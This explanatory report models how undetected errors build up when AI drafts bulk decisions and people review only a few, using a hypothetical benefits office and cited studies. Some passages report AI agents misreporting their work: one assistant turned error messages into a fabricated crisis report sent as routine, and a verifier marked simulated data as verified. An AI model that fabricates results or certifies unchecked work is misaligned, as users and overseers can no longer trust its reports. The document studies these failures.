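# Undetected errors in AI-assisted decisions that people seldom review

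## What counts as a silent error

A silent error is a wrong decision that has taken effect and that nobody able to correct it has noticed. Such errors matter most in organisations that use an AI system to make or draft decisions in bulk and have people check only a small share of the results. For example, a benefits agency may use AI to draft its awards, or a clinic may use it to write up consultations. The output usually looks finished whether it is right or wrong.

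The concern is older than current AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something goes wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, place today's coding agents in that line of research. Research after Bainbridge's described automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less once it has usually been right. Engineers who run large computer systems face a related problem called gray failure, in which a component degrades while the monitoring software reports no fault. Both problems can occur in an office that relies on AI drafts.

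The decision pipeline is the path from an application to a decision that takes effect. It includes the AI's output and, for some cases, a review, which is a check by a person who can still change the decision. Review is sparse when it covers only a small share of decisions or happens only at long intervals.

### An office with 10,000 decisions a month

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads 10,000 applications and their supporting documents each month. For each application, it drafts a decision on whether to award benefits and how much. Four rates describe what happens next.

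- The model error rate, e, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before any review. Here e = 4%.
- The review rate, r, is the share of decisions that a person checks. The office picks 5% of its cases at random, so r = 5%.
- The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. Here c = 60%.
- The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. It starts at zero.

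At a 4% error rate, 400 of the drafts are wrong. The random draw sends 20 of them to reviewers, and nobody looks at the other 380. The reviewers correct 12 of the 20 and let 8 through, so 388 wrong decisions take effect that month without anyone noticing. These figures are averages, and reviewers might get a dozen wrong drafts in one month and nearly thirty in another.

The office's records barely show this. The review log for the month contains 500 cases, 12 of them corrections and 488 approvals. The 8 wrong approvals look exactly like the 480 right ones, and the 380 errors that no reviewer saw do not appear.

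| AI output | Does a reviewer see it? | What the reviewer does | Cases a month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | – | 9,120 | Correct decision |
| Right | Yes | Accepts it | 480 | Correct decision |
| Right | Yes | Changes it to a wrong answer | 0 (about 5 if f = 1%) | Silent error |
| Wrong | No | – | 380 | Silent error |
| Wrong | Yes | Accepts it, or changes it to another wrong answer | 8 | Silent error |
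| Wrong | Yes | Corrects it | 12 | Correct decision |

If a reviewer suspects that a payment is wrong but replaces it with another incorrect figure, this counts as a miss under the definition of c.

For N decisions a month, the number of new silent errors is N × [e(1 − r) + er(1 − c) + (1 − e)rf]. The three terms in the bracket are the rates of wrong drafts that nobody reviews, wrong drafts that a reviewer misses and right drafts that a reviewer makes wrong. If f is zero, the bracket reduces to e(1 − rc), so review removes a share rc of the model's errors, here 3%. A flawless reviewer who checked the same 5% of cases would still leave 380 silent errors a month. The existing reviewers would leave 160 if they checked all 10,000 cases and kept their catch rate.

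The count in the row for spoiled drafts rises quickly with f, because reviewers see 480 correct drafts for every 20 wrong ones. At f = 2.5%, they spoil as many drafts as they correct, 12 of each. Clinicians do spoil correct answers in experiments. *Reply to: False Conflict and False Confirmation Errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) tabulates 1,508 diagnoses of skin lesions in which clinicians first judged alone and then saw an AI's advice. The AI was right in 1,212 of them, but in 218 of those, or 18%, the clinician still ended with the wrong answer. In 58 of those 218, the clinician had also been right at first and then switched. A clerk approving a finished draft probably overrides the AI far less often than a specialist who has already committed to a diagnosis, so the 18% doesn't estimate f for an office, though it does give a reason to measure it.

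The catch rate also depends on two steps, since somebody has to spot the error and then correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food-assistance programme SNAP, models these steps separately. In its base case, AI flags 80% of detectable errors and people correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, which makes a combined catch rate of 64%. This rate excludes some types of error, which the simulation treats as invisible however well the AI detects the rest. An average c of 60% may likewise combine errors that reviewers nearly always catch with errors that they never catch.

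An e of 4% does not require a bad model either. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which is about software written by a chain of AI agents, considers a pipeline of N stages that each independently introduce a defect with probability p. If the agents are told to follow the process but nothing enforces it, the chance that a defect ships undetected is at least 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the office's system has to read the documents, establish the income, apply the rules and compute the amount. With an error rate of 1% at each of these four stages, the formula gives a chance of at least 3.9%.

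### Competing definitions

Papers on unnoticed AI errors define them differently. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, defines a defect as whatever an independent audit would find, or "whatever the task's owner would send back". The auditor examines the work after the worker has handed it over, without knowing whether AI helped. Lijo's model gives the rate of escaped defects as q(1 − s), where q is the chance that the draft is defective and s is the chance that the worker's checking finds the defect. Lijo's worker checks every draft, so in the office's notation this rate is e(1 − c). The model assumes that every repair is sound, so it has no term for a correct draft that the checker spoils, although the audit would find one. An escaped defect counts the same whether the client reports it an hour later or never finds out.

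Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They call a defect silent if the code still passes the visible checks, so that people can find the fault only by reading the code, reasoning about the requirements or writing a targeted test. Defects that make the checks fail are called blatant. In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds, and it passed the checks. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" in much the same way, for agent-written code that passes its tests but does not achieve the task's security purpose.

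A definition of this kind describes an output before a person has dealt with it. An error that somebody fixes before handover never takes effect, and participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which Dissanayake and colleagues had a result. In the benefits office, all 400 wrong drafts are silent defects if they pass whatever automatic checks the office runs, and 388 become silent errors. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* adds the stall, in which work halts until a person decides. The office's table leaves this outcome out. A claim on hold for a missing payslip is a stall, and although it may hurt the claimant badly, somebody knows about it.

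In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studies a personal assistant that runs for months and is built from AI agents, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Wu records an incident if the system was failing for a time while all automated indicators stayed green. Green indicators could be weak evidence that the system was working, since 67 of its own checks ran empty lines of code for months and passed. Wu's definition includes duration, unlike a definition based on single outputs. However, it suits faults in machinery better than errors of judgement, because Wu counts cases in which an error signal existed somewhere in the system but failed to reach a person. When an AI misjudges a claim while every component works as designed, there may be no such signal.

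Another possible test is how the user reacts. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure invisible if something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of it. They class 79% of the failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 as invisible. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. Some of those users presumably knew that the answer was bad, so a failure can be invisible to whoever monitors the service even though the user noticed it.

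One definition from medicine is based on agreement between the physician and the AI. Kempt and Nagel proposed that an AI could give a second opinion, and that no further step was needed if it agreed with the physician. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, replied that the two may agree and both be wrong, which they called false confirmation. They distinguished this from false conflict, where a physician who was right defers to an AI that is wrong, and true conflict, where a physician who was wrong overrides an AI that is right. Wies and colleagues added the case where a physician abandons a correct diagnosis that the AI shares, and the four cases that end in a correct diagnosis. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a paper on lung cancer, uses all eight cases.

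To estimate how common false confirmation is, Rosenbacke and colleagues multiply the AI's error rate by the physician's, assuming the two err independently. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) applies this method to the skin-lesion data and gets 6.6% (19.6% times 33.8%). The actual counts in the table by Wies and colleagues are higher. The AI and the clinician's first diagnosis were both wrong in 150 of the 1,508 cases, or 9.9%, and the clinician kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of those. Clinicians made their first diagnosis without the AI's advice, so persuasion cannot explain the excess. More likely, some lesions are hard for both clinicians and the AI to diagnose. Similarly, the claims that a benefits office's AI gets wrong may well be ones that its reviewers also find difficult.

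False confirmation requires a person who has formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The office's reviewers start from the draft, and 380 of the 388 silent errors are in drafts that nobody reviews. Even read loosely, the concept covers only the other 8.

Research on reliance, which studies when people follow AI advice, often leaves out false confirmation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four standard outcomes, all of which start with the person and the AI disagreeing. It excludes cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. That is reasonable for measuring reliance, but a count of errors has to include those cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on a scheme that is closer to the office's table and sorts each case by whether the advice was right and whether the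 person followed it.

### Wrong by what standard, when, and unnoticed by whom

Counting errors among the 388 decisions requires a standard for what the right decision would have been, called the ground truth. If a claimant fails to report a new job, the award may be correct based on the file but wrong given the facts, and an office that judges by the file will count no error. The choice of standard can greatly change the total. *One note in three* (2026), a census of medical notes written by three AI scribes (programs that write up consultations), reports that the share of flagged notes rises from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changes.

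The standard may also contain the same mistakes as the AI. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) point out in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* that a person who accepts the AI's error is then scored as correct, while a person who catches it is scored as wrong. They had one radiologist and two trainees regrade 50 knee X-rays from a public repository, and the panel placed 23 of them in a grade too uncertain to call diseased or healthy. Some benefit claims are just as uncertain, and an office that forces each of them into "right" or "wrong" will produce a more exact count than the cases support.

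Whether a decision contains a silent error can change over time. A wrong draft waiting in a queue has not affected anyone yet. An award that was right in March can become wrong in April because the claimant's rent changes, without any new decision. An error stops being silent when someone who can correct it notices it. The stock of silent errors, meaning the number in force at a given moment, therefore differs from the 388 added each month, because it also depends on how long errors last. Wu's incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu notes that the study necessarily excludes failures that were still silent when it ended, and any office's list of discovered errors has the same gap.

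An error stays silent until it reaches an official with the authority to change the decision, in a form that the official can use. A claimant may see at once that a payment is too low, and a call-centre worker may agree, but the error is still silent if neither can reopen the award. Wu applies a similar test, that the signal must reach a human "in actionable form", and describes an alert that failed it. The alert read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because successive layers of software had stripped out the real cause, an exhausted free quota at a supplier. If an official understands an error and leaves it standing, it counts as a known error rather than a silent one.

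### Random and systematic errors

The 400 wrong drafts could contain unrelated slips, such as a misread digit or a skipped page, or they could all contain the same systematic error, a mistake the AI repeats on every case of a certain kind. For example, it might treat a one-off holiday payment as regular income wherever it appears on a payslip. At the starting rates, either kind of error leaves 388 silent errors a month. Fixing a random slip corrects only one claim, but a reviewer who recognises the holiday-pay mistake can have the office search for all the others, including those that nobody reviewed.

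*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's advice helps settle disagreements mostly when the error is systematic. It adds that random errors are harder to identify and will probably go unnoticed when the tool and the physician agree. Explanations help with systematic errors only if the people involved can recognize them as errors. If the office's training manual contains the same misreading of the holiday-pay rule, reviewers will approve every affected draft, and the catch rate for that kind of claim will be zero regardless of the average.

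Small systematic errors can also go undetected by chance. Suppose a faulty rule affects 40 claims a month. If 5% of claims are reviewed, the chance that reviewers see none of the 40 is 0.95^40, about 13%. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, each affected claim has a 3% chance of being corrected, and the chance that the month's log contains no such correction is 0.97^40, about 30%. The log contains an average of 1.2 such corrections a month, too few to look like a pattern.

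### Review and audit

A review can change a decision before it takes effect. An audit measures errors by independently deciding a sample of cases again. The auditor works from the application and the documents, ideally without seeing the AI's draft or the reviewer's verdict, and compares the answers only after reaching a decision.

A reviewer can find some errors only by making the decision again. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal drafting, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from the draft. A reader can check a citation against the record, but has to redo the research to find a missing precedent because nothing in the draft points to it. A draft benefits letter that omits a disability supplement the claimant is due contains an error of omission. The letter is coherent and its sums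 add up, so a reviewer who reads only the letter will approve it.

An audit should also leave the pipeline unchanged while measuring it. Wu adopted the rule that "audit observes and never mutates" after an automatic audit that also applied its own repairs put the same duplicate entry into the job schedule three times. Wu's audits are software checks rather than human re-decisions, but the same reasoning applies, because an auditor who alters cases during an audit changes what is being measured. The office can correct the wrong awards its auditors find once it has recorded them.

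An office can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by placing known ones, called seeded errors, among the real cases. Seeding gives an estimate of c but not of e, because the office chose how many mistakes to add.

If the office randomly selected 500 of the month's 10,000 decisions after they had taken effect and audited them without making mistakes, it would find about 19 wrong ones. The review log for the same number of cases lists 12 errors that have already been corrected.

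## How undetected errors add up over time

The benefits office makes 388 silent errors this month and about as many next month. The number in force at any moment depends on how many errors the office makes each month and how long each one lasts before somebody finds it or the decision lapses.

### The monthly inflow

Review removes N·e·r·c of the N·e wrong drafts each month. If reviewers never make a correct draft wrong, the inflow is therefore N·e·(1 − r·c), or 388 a month.

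If reviewers introduce errors into a share f of the correct drafts they see, they add N·(1 − e)·r·f errors. Review therefore reduces the number of new errors only when e·c, the share of reviewed drafts that reviewers correct, is larger than (1 − e)·f, the share they spoil. With the office's model, which has a 4% error rate, f must be below 2.5% for review to help. With a 1% error rate, f must be below 0.6%.

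*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives a shorter version of the same formula. The paper is a theoretical study of fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit material that somebody must review. With V outputs, an error probability p and a chance d of detecting each error, Vp(1 − d) errors go undetected. The institution sees and responds to only the other Vpd errors. In the office, d equals rc, or 3%.

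Naito is mainly concerned with growing volume. Suppose applications double to 20,000 a month while reviewers still have time for only 500. The AI now produces 800 wrong drafts a month, and reviewers see about 20 of them and correct about 12, as before. New silent errors rise to about 788 a month, but the review log looks the same. Reviewers could try to keep up by spending less time on each case, but they would probably miss more errors. Naito cites research on patent examiners finding that after promotions cut their hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, with lower average validity.

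Hiring more reviewers postpones the problem. Naito proves that if the review workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. If the workload grows at 30% a year and capacity doubles once but does not otherwise grow, the doubling delays this by 2.6 years. These growth rates are assumptions, and Naito exempts organisations that control their own caseload.

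### From inflow to stock

Suppose that complaints bring to light 2% of the remaining silent errors each month, and that every award lapses after 12 months. Of the 388 errors made in one month, about 380 are still silent a month later and 311 after eleven months. The stock is the sum of twelve such batches:

388 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹¹) = 388 × (1 − 0.98¹²) / 0.02 ≈ 4,180

For a monthly inflow of I silent errors, a monthly discovery share h and a lifetime of L months, the number of silent errors in force is I × [1 − (1 − h)^L] / h. An office that starts using the AI in January has 388 in force at the end of that month, about 1,140 at the end of March and 4,180 at the end of December. The number then levels off because errors leave as fast as they arrive. The review log lists about 12 corrections a month throughout the year.

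| Share of remaining errors found each month | Awards last 6 months | Awards last 12 months | Awards last 24 months | Awards never lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,330 | 4,660 | 9,310 | Grows without limit |
| 2% | 2,210 | 4,180 | 7,450 | 19,400 |
| 4% | 2,110 | 3,760 | 6,060 | 9,700 |
| 10% | 1,820 | 2,780 | 3,570 | 3,880 |

For awards that last a year, doubling the share of silent errors found each month from 2% to 4% reduces the number outstanding by only a tenth, while halving the lifetime of the awards nearly halves it. This is because most errors lapse before anyone finds them. At 2%, complaints uncover about 84 errors a month and another 304 lapse unnoticed, so 78% are never found. If the average error changes a payment by $50 a month, the office's overpayments and underpayments total about $209,000 a month.

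A single discovery share also ignores that some errors are more likely to be discovered than others. Claimants have more reason to complain about a payment that is too low than about one that is too high. If half of the new errors are underpayments, of which complaints uncover 4% a month, and the other half are overpayments that nobody reports, the total stock hardly changes, but it now consists of about 1,880 underpayments and 2,330 overpayments. A survey of awards in force would therefore wrongly suggest that the AI overpays more often than it underpays.

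### The interval between checks

The office could also check for errors on a schedule, for example by re-examining every award once a year. Engineers have a similar problem with safety equipment that normally stands idle, such as a valve that has to close if a tank is about to overflow. If the valve sticks, nobody knows until the next test or emergency.

In their lecture slides *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), Lundteigen and Rausand calculate how much of the time equipment is out of order when only periodic tests reveal its failures. For a component with a constant failure rate λ, the probability that it has failed by time t after the last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Averaging λt over a test interval of length τ gives λτ/2, the share of time the component is failed without anyone knowing. Multiplying by τ gives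 the average downtime per interval, λτ²/2. Only a share λτ of intervals contain a failure, so a failure that a test reveals has lasted half the interval on average.

A complete yearly check of the office's awards would therefore find errors that are six months old on average, and a quarterly check would find errors about six weeks old. If these checks caught every error and nobody complained in between, the average number of undetected errors would be 2,328 with yearly checks (388 a month × 6 months) and 582 with quarterly ones (388 a month × 1.5 months).

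Reliable equipment normally passes many tests in a row. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a component fails on average twice in a million hours and engineers test it once a year. The component passes about 56 tests before it fails one, but by then it has been out of order for half a year on average.

The half-interval result holds only if each check covers every case and finds every error. If the office rechecked a random 5% of its awards each month with the same 60% catch rate, any given error would have a 3% chance of being found each month. Finding it would take 33 months on average, and the award would lapse long before then.

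Some errors also escape a given kind of test no matter how often people repeat it. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish failures that a routine test can reveal from those that stay hidden until a full overhaul or an emergency. If the routine test can reveal a share P of failures, the average hidden downtime is Pλτ/2 + (1 − P)λT/2, where λ is the failure rate, τ is the time between routine tests and T is the time between overhauls. One of their examples has P = 80%, a yearly test and an overhaul every ten years. According to the formula, the 20% of failures that the test cannot reveal cause 71% of the hidden downtime. A disability supplement missing from an award letter is this kind of error if reviewers read only the letter, so reading letters twice as often would not reveal the omission any sooner.

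### How long failures stayed silent in one production system

The personal assistant in Wu's eight-week study had 4,286 automated tests and a daily audit of 827 further checks. If the audit had been able to detect the failures, they would have lasted about half a day on average, but the 22 incidents went undetected for 13 hours to 60 days. Their duration depended less on the complexity of the code than on whether any test covered the location of the fault. The longest-lasting faults occurred between components, for example where the running system differed from the settings the operator had declared.

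In the 13-hour incident, the assistant saved a "task complete" note in a file whose name had a special meaning for the software. From then on it answered every message with a code word, which another component removed before delivery, so the user received nothing. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the diagnosis software recorded their empty output as normal. Wu also calls this period a 60-day investigation, so the operator must have known for part of it that something was wrong.

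People reading the assistant's output as ordinary users discovered about 70% of the failures. They noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Automated tests caught almost none, partly because Wu selected only silent failures, and a failure that a test had caught would not have counted as silent. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them, but that the checks added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring.

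These figures describe one system, and Wu thinks its operator may have been unusually attentive. They also include only failures that someone eventually found, so 60 days is not an upper limit, and the typical failure may well go unnoticed for longer than the study suggests. The people who read a benefits office's output are mostly claimants. They know their own rent and wages, but few know the rules well enough to recognise a wrong calculation.

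### Detection delay for a systematic error

Suppose the AI starts making the holiday-pay mistake, and 0.5% of applications include a one-off holiday payment. It then makes this mistake 50 times a month. A reviewer checking a random draft has a 0.5% chance of seeing an affected one and, if so, a 60% chance of correcting it, so each review has a 0.3% chance of catching the mistake. After n reviews, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.997^n. This reaches 95% at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.997, or about 1,000 reviews.

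At 500 reviews a month, that takes two months, by which time the AI has written 100 wrong drafts. At 50 reviews a month, it takes 20 months, by which time the AI has written 1,000 wrong drafts and the awards from the first eight months have lapsed. The wait can be much shorter, because there is an even chance of catching the mistake within 231 reviews, which take about two weeks at the higher rate and nearly five months at the lower one.

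The delay in detecting a mistake depends on the number of reviews, and the damage also depends on the number of decisions. An office with 100,000 applications a month and 500 reviews would take the same two months to detect the mistake, but its AI would make it 1,000 times in that period.

An average catch rate of 60% may be too optimistic for this kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Participants rejected 82% of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% of the figures whose errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Trained caseworkers would probably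 do better, but the holiday-pay mistake is also a misapplied rule. With a catch rate of 31%, the office would need about 1,930 reviews. The delay grows further if seeing mostly correct drafts makes reviewers less careful.

Catching one instance may not reveal the pattern either. The reviewer sees one payslip and one wrong income figure, corrects the figure and moves on. In an average month, 1.5 of the 12 corrections in the log involve holiday pay, and these may be made by different people and recorded only as "income corrected". If someone has to see three holiday-pay corrections to become suspicious, the office needs about 2,100 reviews for a 95% chance of finding three.

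| Event with a 95% chance | Reviews needed | Time and wrong drafts at 500 reviews a month | Time and wrong drafts at 50 reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catch, c = 60% | 1,000 | 2 months, 100 drafts | 20 months, 1,000 drafts |
| One catch, c = 31% | 1,930 | 4 months, 190 drafts | 39 months, 1,930 drafts |
| Three catches, c = 60% | 2,100 | 4 months, 210 drafts | 42 months, 2,100 drafts |

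In the system Wu studied, operators repaired a script that lacked a necessary line of code, but they recorded the lesson nowhere else. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight other scripts. A safeguard then skipped a new validation step in all eight, and every test still passed. Wu reports no recurrences of faults for which the operators had written an automatic scan of the whole code base.

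### Errors that cause further errors

The formulas so far assume that an error in one decision doesn't cause errors in others. It can do so in at least three ways, and the inflow is higher when it does.

First, errors can carry over through records. If the AI misreads a claimant's income, the office may store the wrong figure and use it again when the award comes up for renewal, so the error outlasts the 12-month award. Suppose that when awards lapse, the office carries 30% of their undetected errors into the next award. Excluding the few that review would catch, the inflow of errors rises from 388 to about 510 a month and the stock from 4,180 to about 5,460. If the office carried over all the undetected errors, the stock would eventually reach 19,400, the same as if awards never lapsed.

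A record can also get worse as an AI edits it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 language models on documents from 52 professional fields. They asked each model to make an edit and then reverse it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the two versions. They chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits, and no person corrected anything along the way.

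The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after two edits, 71.5% after 20 and just under 60% after 100. Models released since the study may do better, given that the GPT models' score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before it. When editing Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content almost perfectly.

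The damage built up unevenly. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same proportion in every round trip as in the first, it would have ended at 56% after 20 edits. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from a few round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points. By the 20th edit, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had included at least one such drop. An office that checked a few edits at random would therefore mostly see good work. Early results were also a poor guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but finished at 48% and 64%.

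Second, errors can add up within a single task when several later steps use a wrong value from an early one. Wu describes a case in which one malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging fault put the error messages where notes for the next step should have been. A language model then turned these messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine report.

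*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) traced such chains in 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents work together. Most of the tasks were questions that required web searches, files or code. For each run, a separate copy of the AI model Claude read the full log. It identified the earliest error that led to the failure and recorded how the error spread and whether anything in the log contradicted it.

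In the larger of the two collections of runs, errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and used it again. The most common starting points were a poor decision made with adequate information (42%) and an invented fact or result (26%). Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented facts.

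In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence. In another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by changing the plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the wrong information. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem came back in a different form.

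Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures do not show how often agents recover from an early error. They also did not have people repeat the annotation. For 88 runs, they could compare Claude's starting point with the decisive mistake that human annotators had marked for an earlier project. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, and Claude's was later in only 11.

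*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first of these problems because its researchers inserted the errors themselves. They took nine e-commerce workflows from an industrial platform, such as recommending products or summarising a live sales session. They replayed each workflow up to a chosen point, gave an AI agent the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure message, and then let it finish the task. The researchers prepared 167 sets of these three versions and tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors.

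The plausible wrong value did more harm than the failure message. The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the failure message, and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. They noticed the wrong value and tried to do something about it in only 21% to 34% of runs, although they could always have gotten the right value by calling the same tool again.

| Type of wrong value in RITE | Noticed | Tasks completed | Share of normal success kept |
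|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Neighbouring category | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| Number in a neighbouring range | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Similar wording with a different meaning | 23% | 31% | 38% |
| Wrong attribute of the right person or item | 27% | 48% | 56% |
| Similar but wrong person or item | 26% | 51% | 61% |

Wrong categories did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can check a number or an identifier against the tool's response, while a wrong category is noticeable only to someone who considers the context. In a benefits office, a comparable error would be classing a self-employed claimant as an employee. Each later step would then apply the employee rules correctly, and the file would be consistent.

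Errors early in a workflow were also more harmful than later ones. Agents noticed early errors more often, in 26% of runs compared with 18% for errors in the middle. Even so, they completed only 31% of tasks with an early error, compared with 38% for middle errors and 40% for late ones. An early error has more steps left to affect. The comparison is rough, because 128 of the 167 errors were early and only 13 were late.

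Noticing an error was often not enough to repair it. Agents that noticed a problem succeeded in 66% of runs if they called the original tool again and in 39% if they did not. Zhang and colleagues also told three of the models to treat every tool result as possibly wrong. The models became more suspicious and rechecked more, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise at all. The true success rates are probably higher than reported, because the AI model that judged the answers accepted 69 of 100 sampled answers, while human raters accepted 89. The same AI model judged all three conditions, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the success rates themselves.

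Third, if the office trains the next version of its AI on its past decisions, each accepted error becomes a training example. Beck and colleagues warn that errors people accept in AI suggestions become part of later models, though they did not train a model to test this. They also cite earlier research which found that people who correct machine-made labels leave more systematic errors than people who label from scratch, whose errors are more random.

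In training data, unrelated slips spread over 10,000 decisions mostly add noise. But the holiday-pay mistake affects 50 decisions a month, and reviewers correct only 1.5 of them on average, so about 97% of the holiday-pay examples teach the new model the wrong rule. If the office also uses its past decisions to test the new model, the model will score well for repeating the mistake.

### When errors do not accumulate

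Some errors never affect the outcome. In one RITE task, the correct average viewing time was 64 seconds and the wrong one was 77, but both were above the 60-second threshold. An AI model used by Zhang and colleagues classified 21 of their 167 wrong values as making no difference to the result. In a benefits office, a misread income has no effect if the correct and misread figures fall in the same band.

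Errors can also cancel out. If an income and a rent are both entered too high, the award may still be correct. Across many awards, overpayments and underpayments offset each other in the budget, though not for the people who receive them. If all 4,180 silent errors were unrelated slips of $50 a month, as likely to be too high as too low, the total would typically be off by only about $3,200 a month. Systematic errors do not cancel like this. The holiday-pay mistake alone would leave about 520 awards in force that are too low, and at $50 each the underpayments would add up to $26,000 a month.

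An undetected error stays in effect only until the decision containing it lapses, so the number in effect at the office levels off at 4,180. A lapse ends the wrong payments but does not correct those already made. After five years, about 14,600 wrong awards would have lapsed without anyone noticing, and the people who had been underpaid would still not have received the money they were owed.

Finally, new information can overwrite an error, provided it comes from the original source. When agents in RITE called the original tool again, 59% received the right value and none received the planted wrong one. Starting again helps less if the fault lies in the method. Wang and colleagues judged that restarting the agents just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agents would have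 repeated it. Likewise, an office that rereads every payslip at renewal will correct most of last year's misread digits, but an AI that still misapplies the holiday-pay rule will put the same wrong income into the new award.

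## How reviewers behave when most outputs are right

The calculations so far assume a constant catch rate of 60%. The actual rate depends on how much else reviewers have to do, what they think of the AI, how much work a correction takes and how often they come across an error. In the benefits office, a reviewer sees an average of 24 correct drafts for every wrong one.

### Monitoring work and rare targets

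In *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950 and wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. A benefits reviewer has to make a decision on every draft, which is less monotonous than watching a dial, but the right decision is nearly always to approve.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested what people do when automation usually works. Volunteers flew a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine for malfunctions. The volunteers were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. They caught far fewer when the routine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference remained in a repeat with 12 people, even with the automated task in the centre of the screen, so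 the volunteers were not simply looking elsewhere.

Parasuraman and colleagues found this complacency only when people had other work to do. People whose sole task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A caseworker who approves drafts between phone calls may therefore catch a much smaller share of errors than a colleague who only reviews.

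Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner isolated the effect of rarity in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for a tool. Searchers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their last answer, which suggested that they had been pressing "no" out of habit. Wolfe's group then allowed corrections in a search of simulated baggage X-rays, but people still missed the rare targets.

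People also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. They had become less willing to answer "yes", rather than less able to see the target. In a benefits office, reviewers who changed in this way would catch a smaller share of errors and wrongly override a smaller share of correct outputs.

### Missed errors in experiments with current AI

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot was lying or a robot's plan was dangerous. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the AI model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others worked through sub-questions that another model, Gemini, had written and mostly answered. At least three people judged each question under each arrangement, and the researchers used the most common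 answer.

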